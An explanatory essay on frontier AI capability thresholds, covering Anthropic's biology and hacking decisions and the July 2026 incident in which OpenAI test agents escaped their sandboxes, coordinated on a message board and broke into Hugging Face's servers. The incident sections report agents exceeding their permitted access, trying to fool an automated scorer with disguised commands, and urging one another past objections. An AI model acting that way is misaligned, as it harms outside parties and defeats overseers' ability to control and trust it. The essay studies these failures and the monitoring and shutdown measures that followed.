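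Evidence on the higher threshold is also thin. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the later Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but notes that the verdict rests mostly on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in an automated test of designing RNA sequences had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may understate what the model can do. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its biology verdict before release, although it had for other risks.

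### Did the threshold work?

Anthropic had its safeguards ready when it first needed them, in large part because of the RSP. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, and says that some other companies have since adopted similar ones. The rule that a threshold counts as crossed when there is doubt also worked as intended. A policy that required proof would have left Opus 4 at ASL-2, and such proof was still lacking nine months later.

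However, the safeguards had a large gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic left the biological weapons filters off for its contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to Anthropic, so the danger was probably lower than it would have been with the same number of public chats. But the gap opened in the month ASL-3 launched and lasted almost a year. Even when a threshold prompts a company to introduce a safeguard, someone has to check that it is switched on everywhere.

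Others think the alarm came too late. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people can supposedly learn only in the laboratory. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who performed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If know-how is a weaker barrier than most experts believe, earlier models that gave good written instructions may already have been dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 4 system card that some experts consider the barrier overstated. One bomb-maker's success with chemistry is limited evidence about growing viruses, but it shows that users' presumed inability to do laboratory work is a poor reason to judge a model safe.

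The absence of an attack does not settle the question either. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so at least some people try. The report cannot show how many attempts went unnoticed, or whether any attempt would have succeeded without the safeguards.

The threshold largely failed as a signal to the outside world. Anthropic had expected to use a crossing to show governments and competitors that a danger had arrived. Instead it had to announce that it was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed, which it says weakened the case for collective action. Because the danger arrived gradually, it was easier to prepare for, but no single result was dramatic enough to persuade others.

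The timing also helped Anthropic. In May 2025, biology was the only danger for which the company could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Crossing the threshold for automated AI research became hard to rule out about six months later, with Claude Opus 4.5. By then Anthropic was already running the ASL-3 classifiers and security controls, although it was still improving them.

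## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in hacking ability

On April 7, 2026, eleven months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic announced its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to put it on general sale. The danger this time was hacking, for which the company's policy had no capability threshold. Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it for security work. About 50 companies had access, according to The Decoder. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and hoped its partners would secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

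### A decision outside the policy

In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic writes that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect five days earlier, cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and automated research.

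Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists skills that might need stronger safeguards but for which the right threshold was unclear. The only entry is "Cyber Operations", which includes discovering new chains of unknown flaws and carrying out large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic's reason for waiting was that defenders might use the same skills well enough to make extra safeguards unnecessary. It also said it would consider restricting access to such models or releasing them in stages, and in April 2026 it did roughly that. Anthropic had therefore named the skill and the likely response at least 11 months in advance, but had never said what level of skill would trigger the response.

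Other developers have struggled with the same problem. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member company names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but thresholds for them can be hard to set. OpenAI's High and Critical levels did cover these threats. Anthropic covers hacking in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with California's Senate Bill 53.

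In an online discussion titled *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one participant took the footnote to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. Another replied that Anthropic might have held the model back over one specific threat, which the policy did not need to cover. The second reading is fair to Anthropic, which did act cautiously. But a threshold is also supposed to let outsiders know in advance what a company will do, and nothing in the policy would have stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos Preview to everyone.

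The decision was a better signal to outsiders than the biology threshold had been, because Anthropic could point to flaws in real software instead of an ambiguous trial. After the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting of bank leaders to discuss how the model might affect financial stability.

### How large the jump was

In most attacks on software, the attacker finds a flaw and then writes an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner never allowed. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers worried most about exploit writing, because Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

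Anthropic's security researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reported the first results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. In one test, they run a model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grade the worst crash it can cause. In another, they give the model crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and ask it for a working exploit. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

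| Test | Score | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs | Basic crashes | 250 to 275 | 595 |
| | Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox | Different flaws exploited | 1 | 4 |
| | Working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Simulated network attack | Average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| | Whole attacks completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In each pair of rows, the first score rose by a factor of 1.4 to 4, while the second, which counts complete successes, started at or near zero. On Firefox, Opus 4.6 had several hundred attempts, and the system card describes a test of 250 attempts for Mythos Preview. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, so its 181 exploits were not 181 separate discoveries. The test also left out some of Firefox's usual protections.

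The network attack shows how a moderate improvement can produce a first complete success. Suppose a model passes each step with probability *p* and stops at the first step it fails. In an attack with *k* steps, it completes an average of

*S* = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*k* = *p*(1 − *p*^*k*) / (1 − *p*)

If all 32 steps were equally hard, an average of 16 completed steps would correspond to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. The chance of failing a step would fall by about half, from 4.7% to 2.4%, and the chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 21% to 46%. A model with a 21% chance would still fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6's zero completions don't prove that it lacked the ability. The steps actually vary in difficulty, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that Opus 4.6 was closer to completing the attack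 than one would think from its zero completions.

AISI also ran capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete the beginner-level ones.

The first AISI results understated the hacking ability of the version that Glasswing partners received. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported tests of a newer version, which completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck on it. AISI concluded that a company can make a notable leap in capability without releasing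 a new model, so testing one version gives only limited evidence about the next.

All of these attacks were on easy targets. AISI's networks had no one defending them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In a separate external test reported in the system card, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs).

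### Ahead of schedule, or on trend

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the hacking trend on an early version of Epoch AI's index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was an estimated 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. That version of the index combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and measured the trend from early 2025.

Newer, harder benchmarks showed a difference in hacking ability between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had launched without a catastrophe. Epoch AI attributes the confusion to two problems with the comparisons. Some used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and each completed AISI's network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Many also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so even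 a large difference in ability would barely show.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised a different objection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He wrote that the model was "right about on trend" for its size and the computing power used to train it, and that people had been forecasting expert-level hacking by AI for years.

Epoch AI measures a model against the ability expected by a given date, while Ball measures it against the ability expected for a given amount of computing power. If a company trains a much larger model than anyone expected, the model can be seven months early by date but exactly on trend for its size.

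If Ball is right, Anthropic could have predicted the jump even though outsiders could not, because it knows the size of its training runs before they start. A rule that triggers tests after a given rise in computing power, like the one in Anthropic's earlier policies, would then work better than a fixed schedule. However, Ball gives no figures, and Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, which suggests that computing power was not the whole explanation. It is harder to time tests around improvements in methods than around larger training runs.

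In the earlier example of a skill that grows by one unit a month, the company needs a margin of 5 units and has 6. A model that arrives seven months ahead of trend adds 7 units, so the company would need a margin of 12. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, it would need 8, which is more than it has. By the definition used here, the jump was sudden for any company that planned around the old trend with a similar margin. Anthropic avoided the worst consequence because most misuse requires access, and it could withhold access while it prepared.

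In May, AISI could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On the security company Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

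Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advance in finding them is uncertain. Finding flaws helps defenders most, so if older models could already do it well, defenders could have started using them sooner.

There is a lot of evidence that the model finds flaws. Carlini and colleagues report thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They hired outside experts to check 198 of the reports, and the experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

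Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models through Glasswing. Spending that much on the search should turn up more flaws even if the model is no better at finding them. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, and nobody has reported what an older model would have found for the same money. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used as examples, but this is easier than finding them because someone has to show the model where to look.

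Results on curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, point the same way. Its maintainers had already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older models were already very good. Curl may also have had few flaws left to find, in which case a good model and an excellent one would have had similar results.

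Anthropic's test on open-source programs is probably the best comparison available, because each model had one run at each entry point. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6 but was the only model to gain full control of a program, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion. The test doesn't fully separate finding flaws from exploiting them, since causing a crash also takes some skill at exploitation.

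The two skills also help each other. A model that can write a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real, so people waste less time on false alarms. Both the curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare noticed how few false alarms there were. For a team with thousands of reports to check, having fewer false alarms may help more than having a longer list of possible flaws.

### Many scores rose, but only hacking stood out

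Mythos Preview was a test of whether dangerous skills arrive together. Its scores rose in many fields at once. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the new trend is taken to begin. But Anthropic judged that the model had crossed neither the higher biology threshold, which covers new weapons, nor the threshold for automated research.

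Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that its hacking skills followed from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". Outsiders cannot check this, but it is plausible, because finding a flaw in a program and fixing it require much the same understanding. It is some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that useful training brings other skills with it. It also shows a limit to Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which a developer could hold back a dangerous skill by leaving out the training for it. Anthropic could hardly have left out hacking without making the model worse at programming, which many of its customers pay for.

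However, programming and hacking are closely related, so biology is a stronger test of the package view. The results there were mixed. Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts at designing and modelling biological sequences. It did better than earlier models at helping people write laboratory procedures for a difficult virus. But it did worse than Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 at evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. When Anthropic asked people to use the model to plan a catastrophic attack, nobody produced a plan without critical shortcomings.

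So the skills mostly rose together, but hacking was the first to reach a level that made Anthropic change how it released a model. This resembles the earlier example of three skills on one scale with thresholds at different heights. It fits neither a picture in which every skill becomes dangerous at once nor one in which each skill develops on its own.

Two facts make it less clear that dangerous hacking ability arrived separately from other dangerous skills. Anthropic had never defined a dangerous level for hacking, so it was comparing an informal judgement about that skill with formal thresholds for the others. It also admits that on "a very literal reading" of the threshold for new biological weapons, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to the people the threshold covers. Anthropic instead asked whether the model was as useful as constant access to a world-leading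 expert, and decided it was not.

Hacking might come first because it is easy to check whether an attempt worked. A crash is easy to detect, and software can find many kinds of flaw with almost no false alarms, so a model can easily try something, see the result, and try again. Byrnes expected easily checked skills to come first unless good judgement carried over from them to other fields. The testers' complaints suggest that it had not carried over very well. In biology, experts said the model overcomplicated its plans and was poor at telling feasible ones from infeasible ones. In AI research, outside testers said it was a poor judge of its own ideas and too confident in its conclusions.

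If those complaints describe the same weakness, it could be the kind of shared bottleneck discussed earlier. Hacking would have arrived first because it depends less on judgement. An improvement in judgement could then push biology and AI research over their thresholds at about the same time. The only evidence for a single weakness is that the two sets of comments sound alike, but a company could test for it by having an expert supply the missing judgement.

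### What warning the earlier trends gave

AISI's hacking trend, described earlier, correctly predicted that models would improve but underestimated how fast. Under the institute's November estimate, the length of task that models could complete would have grown by a factor of 1.5 between November 2025 and April 2026. Under its faster February estimate, the factor would have been 2.1. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both projections.

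AISI can't say precisely by how much, because its test has too few tasks that are hard for these models. Only six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, the leading models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A test without harder tasks can still show that a model is very good, but it can't provide warning about the next model.

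Tests of complete attacks gave even less notice. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and its success rate at writing exploits without human help was close to zero. This was accurate, but a month later it no longer described the company's best model. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits turned out to be a warning sign, as rare successes at a many-step task can be.

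Anthropic had better warning than the public. Early results during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before allowing wide internal use. Staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. When Anthropic published its reassuring description of Opus 4.6 in March, its employees were already using the successor, while anyone relying on public tests could assess only the older model.

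### How much time the restricted release bought

Defenders needed the time mainly to fix flaws. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Under its disclosure rules, Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it, so the deadline for a flaw reported on April 7 would be August 20. Even the flaws reported first could therefore remain unfixed for more than four months.

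By May, GPT-5.5 had matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's network attack test, but not the version partners were using, so the length of Anthropic's lead depends on which version is compared. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. According to Anthropic, Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block hacking and biology tasks, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. The restricted release of Mythos Preview therefore gave Anthropic time to prepare for a general release and gave its partners time to fix their software. Anthropic had monitored those partners' use of Mythos Preview for misuse but blocked nothing, because blocking would have interfered with legitimate security work.

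Models with openly published weights matter more in the long run, because nobody can withdraw them or control who uses them. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking. At that pace, counting from April 2026, an open model with skills similar to Mythos Preview's would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, which points to an earlier date, but it warns that the gaps don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's jump. The restricted release therefore probably gave defenders months of extra time rather than years.

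It did nothing about models that attackers could already get. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models. The NCSC is the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on digital security.

### The rise in attacks by the autumn

In late November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, organisations in several industries had reported attackers using AI agents with software designed for testing security. The agents automatically searched internet-connected systems for weaknesses, and some of the attacks shut down services or broke into systems. The attackers used cheap open models or bought access to other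 models from illegal resellers.

The autumn attackers exploited known flaws with ordinary tools, but they could now work faster and more persistently at low cost. They needed only models that were good enough to try known methods on a great many targets. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of a different danger, that a model would find unknown flaws and build complete attacks on them.

The rise came after the period covered by the NCSC's annual review, published on November 3, so the review's figures are best read as a baseline. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* gives the period as September 2025 to August 2026. The centre received 1,831 reports of attacks that year. It had to help with 337 of them, and 80 were nationally significant. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails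 and the misuse of valid accounts. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the subject of the next section, also came before the rise.

According to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, the NCSC thought attackers were more likely to use AI to extend existing methods than to find new flaws. But in the last week of October, governments and companies had to install urgent updates after researchers used AI to discover two critical flaws in a programming language vital to 70% of the world's websites.

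It is hard to say how much worse the autumn would have been if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Epoch AI expected that wide availability would force organisations to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. The NCSC's report included no new flaws. This could be because the restriction helped, but it could also be because old flaws that victims had never fixed were enough for the attackers.

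A threshold for hacking would probably have made little difference to the autumn attacks. Developers apply thresholds to their newest and strongest models, but those attacks depended on price and availability. A level of skill that looked tolerable in one expensive model can become a problem once thousands of people can cheaply run a model with the same skill. To catch this danger, a developer or government would have to keep reassessing older and weaker models as they become cheaper, including those that passed their tests when new.

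## The Hugging Face incident as a warning shot

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, though nobody had told them to break in. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had thresholds for hacking and had already rated one of the models involved. Its staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

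### How a test became a break-in

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model receives software with a known flaw and must write an exploit that retrieves a hidden answer. OpenAI ran many copies of its models as separate agents, each in a sandbox without direct internet access. Most of the damage came from agents using an unreleased research model, Internal Model 1 (IM1), which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model.

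The behaviour began in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 12 an agent that was supposed to be working alone left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others replied with their own notes, and the service became a message board. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet. OpenAI cleared the board in early July while repairing the service, but on July 8 agents in the hacking test set up a new one and got back online. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* that, according to METR, 1,206 agents then used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages, and over 700 of them took part in the attack.

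From July 11 to 13, the agents used leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. It linked the alert to the intrusion on July 20 and told the public on July 21. OpenAI's August report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the event a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

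The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. But Hugging Face also says that AI safeguards hindered its investigation. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff had to switch to an open model. The agents they were investigating had been running with reduced safeguards.

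OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then investigated independently and found a stranger motive. Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents had already found a way to work out the answer to any task, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they got it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

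### What the thresholds had said

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated two days before the intrusion, rates Sol as High in hacking and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI gave no rating for IM1 in its announcements about the incident, although it described the model in July as even more capable than Sol (OpenAI, 2026).

A High rating would not have helped much, because OpenAI never intended to release IM1. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, but only a Critical model also needs them during development.

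It is debatable whether the agents reached the Critical threshold. A model can count as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The technical report says the incident showed that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments", which comes close. But leaked passwords made the attack easier, and the definition describes what one model can do, whereas hundreds of agents pooled their work here. OpenAI says this let them do much more than any agent could have done alone. A company that tests each agent separately will therefore underestimate what a group of them can do.

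A more basic problem is that the harm happened during a test designed to measure the dangerous skill. Safety frameworks rely on such tests to show which safeguards a model needs. Testers remove safeguards to see everything a model can do, so the model is least restrained before its developer knows how capable it is. The earlier inequality for safety margins also leaves out harm from testing. For hacking tests, a company has to choose the sandbox before it has any results, so the sandbox should be strong enough to contain the most capable model the company could plausibly have built.

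### A skill and a willingness to cheat

To break into Hugging Face, the agents had to find and exploit software flaws, keep working for days, and share what they learned. They also had to be willing to cheat. A hacking score is a poor measure of persistence, teamwork or honesty.

OpenAI later found evidence of the missing factors in its training records. During a training run that contributed to IM1, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat and shared information with one another when they were not supposed to. Some of this behavior earned them higher scores, so training reinforced it.

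Impossible tasks made matters worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks surrounding systems during the test. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A model's willingness to attack can thus change enormously while its underlying skill stays about the same. If a company runs a model *N* times, the model attempts a break-in in a share *t* of those runs, and a share *s* of the attempts succeed, then

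expected break-ins = *N* × *t* × *s*

Suppose a company runs a model 10,000 times, the model tries to break in once in every 1,000 runs, and 20% of its attempts succeed. The company should expect 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 2 break-ins. If the model becomes ten times as likely to try, the company should expect 20. A hacking test measures the success rate, *s*, which is 20% in both cases, so it would not detect the change.

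The formula also holds only if runs don't affect one another. In July they did, because every agent on the board could use what one agent discovered. Agents also changed one another's minds. One objected that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message. Others read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. So testing a model alone could be as misleading about whether it cheats as about how skilled it is.

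### Do warning shots change behaviour?

AI safety researchers were arguing about events like this long before one happened. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10% did. He argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone who hears it knows that the others know about the fire too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for AGI, because each new advance would be open to dispute. Even experts can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

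Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people rarely wait for a single signal before responding to a risk. More often, evidence builds up, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and the discussion grows. She agreed that groups can be too slow to show concern, but thought the lack of one decisive alarm mattered less than Yudkowsky suggested.

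Soares doubts that even an obvious warning sign would lead governments to restrain AI. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022), he points out that governments did not ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Soares thought a ban should have been much easier than restraining AI, because few people profit from such research and its danger is easier to understand.

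The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody has established that research caused the pandemic, so COVID-19 was a less direct warning about laboratories than the July attack was about AI agents. A few companies can also change how they train AI without a worldwide agreement. In May 2025, after Soares wrote, a US executive order restricted federal funding for gain-of-function research, but the order came more than five years after the pandemic began and fell well short of a global ban.

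A warning helps only if a sign occurs, people recognise what it means, and they then act on it. Yudkowsky doubts that people will recognise the sign together, and Soares doubts that they will act even if they recognise it. Capability thresholds are an attempt to solve both problems by settling in advance what counts as a sign and what should follow.

### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack or discover it sooner.

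| Date | Sign | How OpenAI understood it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Incident-response leaders did not grasp its importance, even by July 5 | Kept training |
| June 27 | Security alert about activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
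| July 5 | Investigators found that someone had taken control of the shared service | As a security breach, without seeing what the agents' messages meant | Repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unknown AI agents | As another company's problem | Asked whether its own data was safe |
| July 19 | Alert about unusual use of internal accounts | As its own models' doing, and by the next day as linked to Hugging Face | Stopped the test and began shutting the model down |

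The first of these signs came about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the June alert 14 days before. OpenAI stopped the test quickly once it understood what was happening. Most of the delay was between seeing a sign and understanding it, and more frequent capability tests would not have shortened this gap.

The June alert is the hardest to excuse, because responders had traced the activity to its source and still let the test continue. It somewhat resembles the smoke experiment, in that several people saw something odd and the work went on. But OpenAI's account does not suggest that they were afraid of looking foolish. The people who had seen the message board and the people with the power to stop the test understood the situation differently. Clear rules about whom to tell and who can stop a run are an easier remedy for that than a more dramatic warning sign.

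Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, so this was an easier test than a new incident would be. An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody did in June.

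### What changed afterwards

After July, OpenAI shut down IM1 and the models derived from it, and it paused some training in August. It also began monitoring the reasoning of all models at Sol's level or above whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI estimated that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Responders who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

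The monitoring rule fills part of the gap in the framework because it covers models rated only High, including ones that OpenAI never plans to release. However, the incident may not be the only reason for the rule. OpenAI was also responding to signs that Astra might have Critical hacking skills, and it told Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

The new system was soon tested. On September 20, another model in training reached the internet through a configuration error and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France. The monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as intended, and according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, it took more than two hours for someone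 to stop it by hand. Detection now took minutes instead of weeks, but stopping the run still took at least four times as long as the new 30-minute limit.

OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports, and abandoned the model that had escaped. In November, it set out its new requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Advanced models now train without live internet access, and a central control can stop a research run within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI is also introducing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for the next step. It accepts that these measures slow its releases. The central control works only if someone gives the order, so it would have made no difference in June, when staff decided to let the test run.

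These changes are burdensome enough to be evidence against the strongest reading of Soares's argument. But tightening one company's practices is much easier than the worldwide coordination he was writing about, and OpenAI has kept considerable discretion. In September, it published guidelines that cover reinforcement learning but not how it uses or releases finished models. They describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

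OpenAI has also become more open about its failures. It has disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October, and set itself a limit of six working days for disclosing simple cases, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. But disclosure remains voluntary, and complex cases can take longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents at every company, and that it had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers misbehaving.

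Outside the companies, the response has been mostly talk and proposals. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident when he called for an industry-wide slowdown. Two members of the US Congress named it as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated July 13, before anyone outside the two companies knew of the attack, so the incident did not inspire it. The bill would also require companies to report serious incidents only if they happen outside structured testing, so a company could argue that it need not report a similar incident.

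Cotra thinks this may be the last warning shot this clear. She feels that the July attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. This is a personal impression, and readers of her essay asked how agents could get from controlling a company's computers to controlling anything else. Her concern about future warnings has firmer support. About 7% of the records her team examined contained disguised commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, which is partly why investigators could reconstruct so much. If later models try to deceive investigators too, a company could have excellent rules for responding to warning signs but fail to detect any.

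## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Skill at AI research differs from skill at hacking because it can improve every skill that later models have, including biology. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this ability, and on November 10, 2026, it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and did not claim that any existing model had crossed the threshold.

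### One skill that speeds up the rest

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains that speeding up AI research alone could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly. The threshold also covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because this probably suits its models best and is easier to assess.

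Tom Davidson, who studies this scenario at the nonprofit Forethought Research, suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top people may be behind today's biggest advances, whereas a company with an AI of the same ability could run thousands or millions of copies. Estimates from interviews with AI researchers suggest that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. Davidson worries most that this acceleration would come just as the most extreme risks were emerging.

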